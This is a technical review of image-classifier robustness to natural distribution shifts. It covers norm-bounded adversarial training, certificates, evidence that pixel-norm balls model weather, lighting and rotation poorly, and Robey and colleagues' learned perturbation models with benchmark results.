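# Robustness to natural distribution shifts beyond norm-bounded perturbations

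## Background: perturbation sets, adversarial training and certificates

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "yield". Developers train it on labelled examples, and it usually does well on new pictures from the same source. It often does much worse after a distribution shift, which is a difference between the training data and the data it is used on. Snow, dusk, a dirty lens or a different camera can cause one. Robustness researchers try to prevent the resulting drop in accuracy.

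Most of this research, and nearly all of the part with mathematical guarantees, has dealt with the narrower problem of small additive pixel changes of limited size. Snowfall changes too many pixels by too much to fit that description. Around 2020, several groups began to replace the size limit with a model of how images vary in the world. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) call this a model of natural variation in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, while Wong and Kolter (2020) use the term learned perturbation sets in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*. Both groups keep the training methods of the older work but apply them to a different set of inputs, so this section starts with those methods.

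### From average loss to worst-case loss

An image x is a list of pixel intensities; a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them. A neural network h with weights w turns x into a score for each label and predicts the label with the highest score. Training needs a measure of error that varies smoothly with w, usually the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label y. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

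Standard training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the weights with the lowest average loss over the N training examples:

minimize over w: (1/N) · Σ loss(h(x_j), y_j)

The expected loss over the distribution the examples come from cannot be computed directly, so ERM uses this average instead. The substitution is sound as long as future inputs come from the same distribution, but ERM provides no guarantee for inputs from other distributions.

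Defining robustness requires a perturbation set S(x), the set of inputs that should receive the same label as x. In most of the literature, S(x) is a norm ball, which contains every x + d where the size of d is at most eps. The l2 norm measures size as the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes, and the l-infinity norm as the largest change to any one pixel. The theory doesn't require a norm, though. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, requires only that S(x) not be empty, and recovers ordinary classification error by letting S(x) contain only x. Choosing S(x) is a judgement about the world, because the set should cover the conditions that will occur without including images whose true label differs from that of x.

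An adversarial example is a member of S(x) that the network misclassifies although it classifies x correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one min-max objective:

minimize over w: E over (x, y) of [ max over x' in S(x) of loss(h(x'), y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack on a given network, and the outer minimum is adversarial training. For the attack they use projected gradient descent (PGD), which in an l-infinity ball repeats this step:

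x_new = clip( x_old + a · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x_old) )

For each pixel, the gradient gives the direction that raises the loss. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so each step moves every pixel by the same amount a, and clipping then brings any pixel more than eps from its original value back to the nearest allowed value. Take a pixel of intensity 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, with eps = 8 and a = 3. If the gradient stays positive, the pixel goes to 103, then 106, then 108, because 109 is outside the ball. After several steps, training updates the weights using the perturbed image instead of the original. Each PGD step requires a forward and backward pass through the network, so adversarial training takes several times as much compute as ERM.

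The loss has many local peaks, so the search is not guaranteed to find the highest. Mądry and colleagues tested this on a handful of images by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball around each one. The peaks lay far apart, but their heights clustered tightly with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack based on gradients alone would do much better, though they conceded that isolated higher peaks might exist. Their evidence comes from l-infinity balls, so it would take separate experiments to show whether gradient search works as well inside a set that a generative network produces.

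### Three meanings of "robust"

Papers in this field use "robust" for three different quantities, so readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about another.

One measure of robustness is average accuracy on shifted data. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines corruption robustness as a classifier's average accuracy on test images altered by corruptions such as fog or blur, each drawn at its approximate real-world frequency. The choice of corruption does not depend on the classifier.

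Accuracy against the worst perturbation that a search finds is a harsher measure than average accuracy. A classifier that handles 95 of 100 snow levels on every image, and fails on the other five, has an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-case accuracy of zero. The argument for measuring the worst case, even when no adversary chooses the conditions, is that nobody knows in advance which conditions a deployed system will meet, or how often. Training can optimize either measure. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) compare the min-max objective with a version that replaces the maximum with an average over random perturbations, and judge that the averaged version leaves classifiers too fragile to small perturbations.

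An attack can miss inputs in S(x) that the model gets wrong, so accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point to many defences that stronger attacks later broke. A certificate is a proof that the prediction stays correct for every member of S(x), so the share of test images with a certificate is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy.

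### Shifted populations and changed inputs

S(x) is defined for a single input, whereas a distribution shift changes a whole population. *Model-Based Domain Generalization* (Robey, Pappas and Hassani, 2021) gives conditions under which a change to each input can represent a shift of the population. Its running example is microscope images of cells, whose lighting and staining differ between hospitals. First, there must be a function G such that the images from hospital z have the same distribution as G(X, z), where X follows a distribution common to all hospitals. Second, the change must preserve the relation between image and label, so that a cell's probability of being cancerous is the same under any stain. When both conditions hold, the expected loss at hospital z is the expected loss on G(X, z), and the hardest hospital is the z that maximizes it.

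In that problem a single z applies to the whole population, whereas adversarial training allows a separate worst z for each image. The average of these per-image maximum losses is at least as large as the highest average loss under any single z, so a low adversarial loss over G implies a low loss at every hospital that G can represent. This bound is somewhat pessimistic, because no real hospital gives each slide its own worst-case stain.

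The conditions allow covariate shift, a change in which images occur, but exclude concept shift, a change in what an image implies about its label. ColoredMNIST, a standard case of concept shift, colours handwritten digits according to their label, and the link between colour and label differs from one domain to the next. The algorithm of Robey, Pappas and Hassani still did well on it, although their theory does not cover this case. The conditions also exclude a change in the mix of classes, such as a city with more stop signs.

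The Wasserstein distance between two distributions pairs up their points so that they move as little as possible. The infinity version measures the longest move, and the 1-version measures the average move. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, prove that the worst-case loss when each input can move by up to eps equals the worst expected loss over all distributions within infinity-Wasserstein distance eps, with the labels held fixed. Bounding the average move by eps is a looser constraint, because it allows a shift that leaves nine images in ten untouched and moves the tenth by 10 eps. Fog behaves rather like this, since it is absent on most days and thick on a few. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, use a bound on the average move to certify accuracy over a population.

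### Two routes to a certificate

Output bounding computes limits on a network's outputs for a whole set of inputs at once. If a unit computes 2a − 3b, where a and b each lie between 0 and 1, its output lies between −3 and 2. A common next operation replaces negative values with zero, which leaves a range from 0 to 2. Repeating this layer by layer gives a lower and an upper limit on the score of every label. If the lowest possible score of the correct label exceeds the highest possible score of every other label, no input in the set can change the prediction.

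This procedure, interval bound propagation, is fast but gives loose bounds because it ignores the dependence between units. For example, if a lies between 0 and 1, it returns a range from −1 to 1 for a − a, which is always zero. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) trained networks on the upper bound of the worst-case loss, with a careful schedule, and the networks changed during training so that the bounds became tight.

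Interval bounds are conservative, so they yield either a proof or no answer. Exact methods yield either a proof or a counterexample, but the computation grows quickly with the size of the network. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues knew of no exact method that had gone beyond networks of about 100,000 activations. Scale is still a main concern. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on an edition of an annual competition for verification tools, with eight teams and 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) again compares tools on scalability and speed. All of these tools need the input set in explicit mathematical form.

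Randomized smoothing ignores the inside of the network, and so works at any size. Cohen and colleagues take an arbitrary base classifier f and build a new classifier g, which returns the label that f gives most often to copies of x with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation sigma. Call the probability of that label p_A. If p_A exceeds one half, g returns the same label for every x + d whose l2 size is below

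R = sigma · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function Φ. With sigma = 1 and p_A = 0.9, R is about 1.28. Raising p_A to 0.99 gives about 2.33.

The proof bounds how far A's share of the noisy copies can fall when d is added to x, which moves the whole cloud of copies by d. We know only that f gives label A to a share p_A of the original cloud. Among all classifiers that do this, the one whose share for A falls furthest has a flat boundary at right angles to d. Its share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖d‖/sigma), where ‖d‖ is the l2 size of d. In the example, a move of length 1 reduces the share from 0.9 to about 0.61, and a move of length 1.28 reduces it to one half, where the majority vote can flip. Any other classifier with the same p_A keeps at least as large a share for A. Since f could be this worst-case classifier, p_A alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

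Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the label and 100,000 more to find a lower confidence limit on p_A, with at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. The finite number of copies caps the radius at around 4 sigma, even if every copy gets the same label. More noise allows larger radii but destroys detail, and f has to be trained on noisy images to classify them at all. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they certified 49% of test images at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3. A radius of 1 is enough to change a thousand pixels by 8 levels each, but a change in the weather alters an image far more. However, the theorem applies to any vector to which Gaussian noise can be added, including the control of a perturbation model.

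### Generative networks and latent codes

A generative network produces an image from a latent code z, a list of numbers much shorter than the list of pixels and usually drawn at random from a normal distribution. Small changes to z tend to produce small changes in the image's content. A perturbation model G(x, z) also takes an image x as input, and z controls how the output differs from x, for instance in the amount of snow or the direction of the light. The learned perturbation set contains every output G(x, z) with z in a chosen region, usually a ball of radius eps. The norm bound now applies to z instead of the pixels, and a small change in z can alter every pixel. Training determines what each coordinate of z does, rather than the designer, so someone has to check what the set contains.

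A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which turns latent codes into images, and a discriminator, which estimates the probability that an image is real rather than generated. Training alternates between improving the discriminator's estimates and changing the generator to make them less accurate. Ideally, the generated images end up with the same distribution as the real ones, and the discriminator can do no better than assign every image a probability of one half. Because training compares collections of images, a GAN can learn from unpaired data, such as one folder of clear scenes and another of unrelated snowy ones. The basic objective does not force the output to keep the content of the input x, so GANs that translate images need extra loss terms to preserve it. GANs can also omit rare kinds of image, so a perturbation set built from one may lack some conditions.

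A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns by reconstruction. An encoder maps an image to a normal distribution over latent codes, and a decoder maps a code drawn from it back to an image. The training objective combines reconstruction accuracy with a penalty on the gap between the encoder's distribution and a prior, the distribution from which codes will come later, when there is no image to encode. A conditional VAE gives every part an additional input. Wong and Kolter use the original image x as that input and its perturbed version x̃ as the image to reconstruct, so they need paired data. They maximize the right-hand side of

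log p(x̃ | x) ≥ E over z from q of [ log p(x̃ | z, x) ] − KL( q(z | x̃, x), p(z | x) )

Here q is the encoder, which takes both images as input, p(z | x) is the prior, which depends only on x, and p(x̃ | z, x) is the decoder. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. After training, only the prior and decoder are needed to perturb a new image.

### The benchmarks

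Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption (noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts) to ImageNet's validation images, at five severities each. CIFAR10-C is their counterpart for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. *CURE-TSR* (Temel, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) assembles about 2.2 million images of 14 types of traffic sign, from Belgian streets and a simulator, with 12 conditions such as rain, snow and haze at five levels.

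Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the benchmark corruptions because they want to measure performance on novel ones. The benchmark is therefore easier for a classifier whose perturbation model was learned from those same corruptions. All three collections also use artificial conditions. Temel and colleagues added theirs with the video-effects program Adobe After Effects, so a high score under "snow" measures performance on rendered snow.

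## Why additive norm-bounded perturbations describe natural change poorly

A norm ball around an image can cover faint pixel noise without including images of other classes, but a ball large enough to cover a change in lighting, weather or camera position often includes them.

### How large ordinary changes are

Brightening a 32 by 32 colour image by 0.2, on an intensity scale from 0 to 1, raises all 3,072 values by 0.2 unless some pixels are already close to white. The change has an l-infinity size of 0.2 and an l2 size of 0.2 · √3072, or about 11.1. The usual radii on CIFAR-10 are 8/255 (about 0.031) in the l-infinity norm and 0.5 in the l2 norm. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses both to compare 706 classifiers trained to resist norm-bounded attacks. The brightening is more than six times the l-infinity radius and 22 times the l2 radius, yet the correct label would still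 be obvious to anyone.

A slight camera movement can cause an equally large change. Suppose the left half of the image is black, the right half is white, and the picture shifts by one pixel. One column of 32 pixels flips, so 96 values change by 1. The l-infinity size of the change is 1, the largest possible, and the l2 size is √96, or about 9.8. If the image consists of black and white stripes one pixel wide, the same shift inverts it completely, and the l2 size is about 55.4, the greatest distance between any two images of this format. A patch of clear sky would hardly change, so the size of the change depends on the picture as well as the movement.

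A drastic change can also have a small norm. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows an ImageNet photograph in which a change of l2 size 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple. Brightening a 224-by-224-pixel photograph by only 0.05 is a slightly larger change, with an l2 size of 19.4.

### Why a larger radius does not help

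Enlarging the ball to include natural changes fails completely at an l-infinity radius of 0.5. Every pixel intensity between 0 and 1 lies within 0.5 of the midpoint, so the ball around every image contains the same flat grey picture. A classifier can give that picture only one label, so it is wrong somewhere in the ball of every image from any other class. With ten equally common classes, its worst-case accuracy cannot exceed 10%.

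A norm ball large enough to include an ordinary change in brightness can also include changes that alter or erase what an image shows. Raising every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, requires an l-infinity radius of 51/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite CIFAR-10 experiments in which l-infinity changes of 25/255 reliably misled human labellers, and others in which changes of 32/255 could blend one class into another. If two images of different classes nowhere differ by more than twice the radius, their l-infinity balls overlap, and no classifier can be right throughout both. The l2 norm has the same problem. The same brightening requires an l2 radius of 11.1, and an image's l2 distance from flat grey is 55.4 times the root-mean-square deviation of its values from 0.5. A ball of that radius can therefore erase any image whose deviation is 0.2 or less, such as a hazy scene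 of middling brightness.

They also give a general argument. For an image x, let eps* be the size of the smallest change that turns it into a recognizable member of another class, and suppose that some harmless change, such as a brightening, is larger than eps*. If the radius of the perturbation ball around x is below eps*, the ball omits the brightening, and a classifier that is robust over the whole ball may still fail on it. If the radius is above eps*, the ball includes an image of another class, and training pushes the classifier to give that image the label of x. The classifier's prediction then stays the same when it should change, an error they call excessive invariance.

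A better distance cannot remove the problem entirely. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always places images of x's own class closer to x than images of other classes is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. With such a distance, one could label any new image correctly by using the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

To see whether real defences have this fault, the researchers attacked classifiers of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each of 100 test digits, an algorithm found the closest training digit of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and altered the test digit to resemble it as far as the radius allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand under the same limits. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and original digits. At an l-infinity radius of 0.4, at least 70% of the labellers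 agreed on a digit other than the original for 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones.

One of the classifiers they tested had a certified accuracy of 87% at that radius. It kept the original label on 96% of the automatically generated images, as its certificate implied, but it agreed with the human labels on only 63% of them and on 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was correct, but the set of images it covered included some that people saw as other digits. Robust training made the problem worse. On the automatically generated images at radius 0.3 that people labeled differently from the originals, an undefended network gave the new label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at that radius never did. That comparison rests on a few dozen images at most.

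Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which researchers had achieved robustness at such large radii. Their results therefore don't show that a CIFAR-10 classifier trained at 8/255 is excessively invariant, but they are a reason against raising the radius to cover natural changes.

### Thousands of directions, where nature uses a few

A norm ball around a small colour image extends in 3,072 dimensions, one for each pixel value. Natural changes usually have far fewer degrees of freedom. Uniform brightening moves the image along a single direction, a rotation within the image plane depends on one angle, and a change in the background colour of a digit depends on three numbers. Robey and colleagues describe the images that a perturbation model can make from x as a surface in pixel space, whose dimension is at most the number of coordinates in z and usually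 far below the number of pixels. The surface can still extend far from x.

Random noise hardly moves an image along such a surface. A random perturbation of l2 size 11.1 is as long as the brightening, but it typically changes the image's average intensity by only about 0.0036, less than one step on the scale from 0 to 255. Nearly all of the perturbation is speckle. An attack such as PGD optimizes the direction of the perturbation and could in principle brighten the whole image, but an l-infinity radius of 8/255 limits the brightening to eight steps.

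*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, by Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), tests a natural change with only three parameters. Their attack rotates an image by up to 30 degrees and shifts it horizontally and vertically by up to about 10% of its width, which is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10. With so few parameters, they could try all 775 combinations of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts on each image. They counted an image as correct only if the classifier classified it correctly under every combination. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results.

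| Training method | Unmodified images | Random rotation and shift | Worst of 775 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| Adversarial, l-infinity ball | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| Worst of 10 random rotations and shifts | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |

Norm-bounded training raised worst-case accuracy by about 3 percentage points but lowered accuracy on unmodified images by 12 points. On MNIST, worst-case accuracy was 26% for a standard network and only 1.2% for the adversarially trained one. Rotating a picture pushes its corners out of the frame, so Engstrom and colleagues tested whether this loss explained the failures. They repeated the CIFAR-10 test on images with a black border wide enough to keep every pixel in view, and the standard network's accuracy still fell from 91.8% to 6.6%.

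The last row of the table shows adversarial training with a different perturbation set. For each training image, this method draws ten random rotations and shifts and trains on the one with the highest loss, which takes roughly six times as long as standard training. On ImageNet, a standard network had a worst-case accuracy of 31%. Training on random rotations and shifts raised it to only 33%, while the worst-of-ten method raised it to 53%. In both cases, the min-max objective worked far better once the perturbation set matched the change being tested.

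In their experiments, gradient search, which works well in l-infinity balls, did badly on this low-dimensional set. After 200 steps it had reduced the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 63%, while taking the worst of ten random tries reduced it to 20%. Plots of the loss against angle and shift showed many low local peaks where gradient search gets stuck. Low dimension makes exhaustive search feasible, but it also gives gradient search fewer directions in which to escape a local peak. High accuracy under gradient attack inside a learned perturbation set therefore needs checking against random or grid search.

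### What norm-bounded training does to accuracy under corruption

Training on norm-bounded perturbations could still help a classifier handle natural changes, even though those changes lie outside the norm ball. Researchers tested this between 2019 and 2021 on Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruption benchmarks, and their early results contradicted each other.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found that the effect of adversarial training depends on the corruption. On CIFAR10-C, it raised average accuracy from 77% to 81%. Accuracy rose from 68% to 83% under shot noise (a kind of random speckle) and from 57% to 80% under glass blur. But it fell from 90% to 73% in fog, from 95% to 87% under brightness changes, and from 82% to 77% under contrast changes. They also cite an earlier experiment in which adversarial training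 cut accuracy at the most severe contrast level from 85.7% to 55.3%.

Yin and colleagues' explanation uses Fourier analysis, which writes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves carry broad areas of light and shade, and high-frequency waves carry fine detail. Noise has a larger share of its energy at high frequencies than natural images do, while fog and contrast changes act mainly at low frequencies. They added one wave at a time to CIFAR-10 test images, each with an l2 norm of 4, and recorded the error at each frequency. The standard network was fragile at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network withstood high frequencies much better and the lowest ones slightly worse. It had come to rely on broad areas of light and shade, which fog disturbs.

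If fog's concentration at low frequencies fully explained its effect on accuracy, training with low-frequency noise should help. Yin and colleagues tested this with additive noise that had the same average strength as fog at every frequency. A network trained on the noise resisted low-frequency waves better but did worse in fog, with accuracy falling from 96% to 91% at the mildest level and from 74% to 46% at the most severe. They suspect this is because natural images concentrate at low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than broad shading. Fog also reduces the contrast of the scene behind it, which noise drawn independently of the scene does not do. The failure matters more for this report than its explanation, because even noise matched to fog's average frequency content was not an adequate substitute for a model of fog.

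In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) found that l-infinity training could strongly reduce accuracy on ImageNet-C, especially in fog and under contrast changes. They saw the same tendency on corrupted MNIST digits. They noted that this contradicted two earlier studies, one of them on CIFAR10-C.

The choice of radius explains much of the disagreement. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) point out that earlier comparisons used published robust networks, whose radii were chosen for resisting attacks. Their paper, *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, varies the radius. On CIFAR10-C, standard training gave about 74.5% accuracy, l-infinity training at 8/255 gave 73.8%, and l-infinity training at 1/255 gave 82.7%. Training with an l2 radius of 0.1 did slightly better,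 at 83.4%, and lowered accuracy on clean images only from 95.1% to 93.6%. The gains were much smaller on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where the best l2 network reached 48.4% on corrupted images, against 47.5% for standard training. On CIFAR10-C, accuracy on fog and contrast corruptions again fell, even at the best radius.

The corruptions have l2 sizes about ten times the training radius, so these gains cannot come from the training ball containing them. Kireev and colleagues suggest that moving the nearest errors further from an image also moves errors in typical directions further away. They contrast this with training only on Gaussian noise, which in thousands of dimensions nearly always has about the same length if its standard deviation is fixed. The training examples then lie in a thin shell around each image, and the network can overfit to that distance. Adversarial training also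 covers the inside of the ball. Training with a small radius thus seems to smooth the classifier in general, which helps with noise and blur but does not guarantee robustness to any particular kind of weather.

They also replaced the pixel norm with a perceptual distance, which compares the internal activations that two images produce in a network. A low-compute approximation to adversarial training under this distance reached 84.1% on CIFAR10-C and 48.8% on the ImageNet subset, a modest improvement over the l2 ball. AugMix, a method that mixes several ordinary image transformations during training, reached 86.6% and 52.3% without adversarial search.

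### Robustness and shifted accuracy across 706 classifiers

The experiments above compare a few networks at a time. An early analysis accompanying the *RobustBench* leaderboard (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) found a linear relation between performance on original and shifted data. Li and colleagues point out that it covered only three shifts on CIFAR-10 and 39 models. Their own comparison covers 15 corruptions and several separately collected test sets for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

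Accuracy on the original test images predicted accuracy on shifted images well, with a straight line explaining over 90% of the variation between models for most shifts. Li and colleagues found no evident correlation on CIFAR-10, and a weak one on ImageNet, between a model's accuracy under norm-bounded attack on the original images and its ordinary accuracy on shifted ones. They attributed this to differences in how models trade accuracy for robustness. Nearly all the models had some adversarial training, so the result concerns differences among robust classifiers and doesn't show how they compare with standard ones.

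A classifier can do well under distribution shift with almost no norm-bounded robustness. Among their CIFAR-10 models, CARD-Deck, which then led a leaderboard for corruptions, scored 83.5% on shifted images and 1.0% under norm-bounded attack. A ResNet-18 trained with PGD scored 64.6% and 49.4%, respectively. The two models differ in size and design as well as in training, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial training.

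Norm-bounded robustness also falls when the images shift. For CIFAR-10 models trained against l-infinity-bounded perturbations, accuracy under attack fell by 18 percentage points on average, by 30 in fog and by 32 under contrast changes. On ImageNet, a 10-point gain in robustness on clear images came with a gain of about 1 point in fog. Li and colleagues extrapolated their linear fits to a hypothetical ImageNet model with perfect robustness on the original data, and predicted 43% robustness under shift. Existing models are far from perfect robustness, so this figure is better read as a measure of how slowly robustness carries over to shifted images than as a ceiling.

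Robustness in one pixel norm carried over to other radii and other pixel norms, and was associated with robustness to an attack that recolours images within a tight limit. It had almost no relation to robustness against an attack that bends the image, which agrees with Engstrom and colleagues' findings for rotations.

### Where the norm ball remains the better choice

Someone who tampers with an image file can change each pixel separately and wants the changes to go unnoticed. The norm ball's thousands of directions accurately describe this threat, and its small radius is a reasonable stand-in for the need to stay hidden. Perturbations are also useful for studying the classifier. As *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes, the smallest perturbation that changes a prediction shows how close the decision boundary is and in which direction it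 lies.

The norm ball also has an exact definition. As Wong and Kolter note, it contains every perturbation it is meant to contain, whereas a learned set may miss some. Two laboratories that test a defence at 8/255 are therefore running the same test, a common standard they would lack if each trained its own model of snow. This allowed Croce and colleagues to run one standard collection of attacks on every defence in their leaderboard. That collection had already improved on almost all of the evaluations in the original publications.

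Robey and colleagues observe that the norm ball is a special case of a perturbation model, G(x, z) = x + z, where z has the same dimension as the image x and a bounded norm. For rotations, G can instead be a formula from geometry. No comparable formula turns a photograph of a clear street into one of the same street under snow, so that perturbation model has to be learned from data.

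## Perturbation models learned from unpaired images: Robey, Hassani and Pappas

Adversarial training needs only one change to cover natural variation. Robey and colleagues keep the min-max objective and put a perturbation model G in place of the additive change:

minimize over w: E over (x, y) of [ max over z in Z of loss(h(G(x, z)), y) ]

Z is the set of values the nuisance parameter z can take. For each image, the inner maximization finds the condition, such as a certain depth of snow, under which the current classifier has the highest loss. The norm-bounded objective is the special case G(x, z) = x + z. G is used only in training, and the trained classifier takes ordinary photographs as input.

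### Formulas for rotation and background colour

For a few kinds of variation, G can be written as a formula. For rotation, z is an angle between 0 and 2π, and G(x, z) = R(z)x, where R(z) is a rotation matrix. For the background colour of MNIST digits, z is three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. G gives that colour to every pixel with an intensity of 12 or less and leaves the brighter pixels, which form the digit, unchanged.

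Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), describes a test of the colour rule in which classifiers were trained on the original grey digits and tested on digits with randomly coloured backgrounds. Classifiers trained with the rule reached about 99% accuracy. Standard and PGD-trained classifiers got worse on the coloured digits as training went on, and ended below 70%. The thesis reproduces an earlier version of the 2020 paper, with some different experiments and none on ImageNet, so it is not a correction of that paper where the two disagree. Robey and colleagues also presented the work as a workshop poster at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2021.

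### Learning G from two collections of images

For changes that have no formula, such as snowfall, Robey and colleagues learn G from two unpaired collections of images, one in the original condition and one in the changed condition. The images need no labels.

Let P_A and P_B be the distributions of the two collections, and let P_Z be a simple distribution for z, such as a normal one. The requirement on G is

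P_B = G # (P_A × P_Z)

The symbol # denotes the push-forward, the distribution of G's outputs when x is drawn from P_A and z independently from P_Z. Clear scenes combined with random z should therefore yield the same mix of images as the snowy collection. The input z is necessary because one clear scene corresponds to many snowy ones, from a dusting to a blizzard. Training selects the network parameters that minimize a distance between the two sides of the equation.

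Like the basic GAN objective, this condition does not force the output to keep the content of x. If stop signs were more common in B than in A, an exact match would require G to turn some other signs into stop signs.

To tie the output to the input, Robey and colleagues use MUNIT (Multimodal Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation), a framework that Huang and colleagues published in 2018. MUNIT has an encoder and a decoder for each collection. The encoder splits an image into a content code, which should hold what the two collections have in common, and a style code, which should hold the rest. To add snow to a clear image, MUNIT encodes it, discards its style code, draws a new one from a standard normal distribution, and passes the content and the new style to the decoder for snowy images:

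G(x, z) = decoder_B( content_A(x), z )

The new style code is the nuisance parameter z. Training combines four losses:

- The image loss compares each image with the decoder's reconstruction of it from its own two codes.
- The content loss encodes the translated image again and compares its content code with the original one, which penalizes a decoder that changes the scene.
- The style loss checks that the encoder can recover z from the translated image, which penalizes a decoder that ignores z.
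- The adversarial loss comes from two discriminators, one per collection.

Robey and colleagues weight the image loss by 10 and the other losses by 1. MUNIT learns translations in both directions, but they use only the translation from A to B.

None of the four losses uses labels. If the shape of a sign differed systematically between the collections, MUNIT could treat shape as style and change it. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that a learned model is not guaranteed to reflect natural conditions accurately.

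They describe Z in one place as the cube [0, 1]^8 and elsewhere as a cube with sides from −1 to 1. The second cube has two dimensions for small digit images and eight for larger images. Both cubes are narrow compared with the normal distribution used to train MUNIT. In eight dimensions, only about 5% of normally distributed codes fall in the cube from −1 to 1, and about 0.02% in the cube from 0 to 1. If codes far from the centre produce the heaviest snow, the classifier rarely trains on it.

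### Three training algorithms

The maximum over z cannot be computed exactly for a neural network, so Robey and colleagues propose three approximations. All three also train on the unaltered image, giving its loss equal weight.

Model-based robust training (MRT) uses random search. For a batch of images, it draws one random z per image, computes G(x, z) for each, and adds up the losses. It does this k times, usually ten, and keeps the draw with the highest total loss. It then updates the weights using the images from that draw.

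Model-based adversarial training (MAT) applies PGD to z instead of the pixels. It starts z at 0 for every image, computes the gradient through both the classifier and G, and keeps z inside Z. After k steps, usually ten, it trains on the resulting images. MAT needs usable derivatives of G, whereas random search does not.

Model-based data augmentation (MDA) draws k random values of z for each image, usually three, and trains on all k results without searching over z. It therefore minimizes the average loss over conditions instead of the maximum.

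MRT and MDA are the same algorithm when k = 1. With larger k, MRT is still closer to MDA than its description suggests, because the published pseudocode picks the worst of k draws for the whole batch rather than for each image. Suppose each image's loss varies with z roughly normally, with a standard deviation of 1. Choosing the worst of ten draws separately for each image would raise the average loss by about 1.5. Choosing the worst of ten draws for a batch of 64 raises it by only about 0.19, because high losses on some images cancel low losses on others.

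None of the three yields a certificate. They all add G's outputs to the training data. Robey and colleagues later used a learned G to constrain the classifier instead, in their work on model-based domain generalization.

### Results with unlabelled examples of the shift

In the simplest experiments, every method is trained on labelled images from A and tested on new images from B. MRT, MDA and MAT also use unlabelled images from B to learn G. ERM and PGD, which uses an l-infinity radius of 8/255, train without images from B. The fairest comparison is therefore with ADDA (Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation), which receives the same data as the model-based methods. ADDA adjusts a feature extractor until a discriminator can no longer distinguish features of B images from features of A images.

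Four of the seven shifts come from real photographs in SVHN (Street View House Numbers) and GTSRB (German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark). Robey and colleagues sorted both datasets by brightness and contrast. A dark SVHN image has a mean intensity below 60 on a 0–255 scale, and a bright one has a mean above 180. The other three shifts use CURE-TSR's rendered weather. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

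| Shift | ERM | PGD | ADDA | MRT | MDA | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, dark to bright | 30.5 | 36.2 | 60.1 | 70.9 | 69.5 | 52.2 |
| SVHN, low to high contrast | 55.9 | 57.9 | 54.6 | 74.3 | 74.1 | 55.2 |
| GTSRB, dark to bright | 40.3 | 34.7 | 27.6 | 50.4 | 48.3 | 64.8 |
| GTSRB, low to high contrast | 44.5 | 41.9 | 14.7 | 68.4 | 69.4 | 55.1 |
| CURE-TSR, snow | 52.0 | 53.0 | 16.1 | 74.0 | 74.5 | 72.3 |
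| CURE-TSR, haze | 57.2 | 50.9 | 49.2 | 72.5 | 70.0 | 74.6 |
| CURE-TSR, rain | 62.6 | 62.3 | 16.5 | 75.2 | 73.7 | 75.3 |

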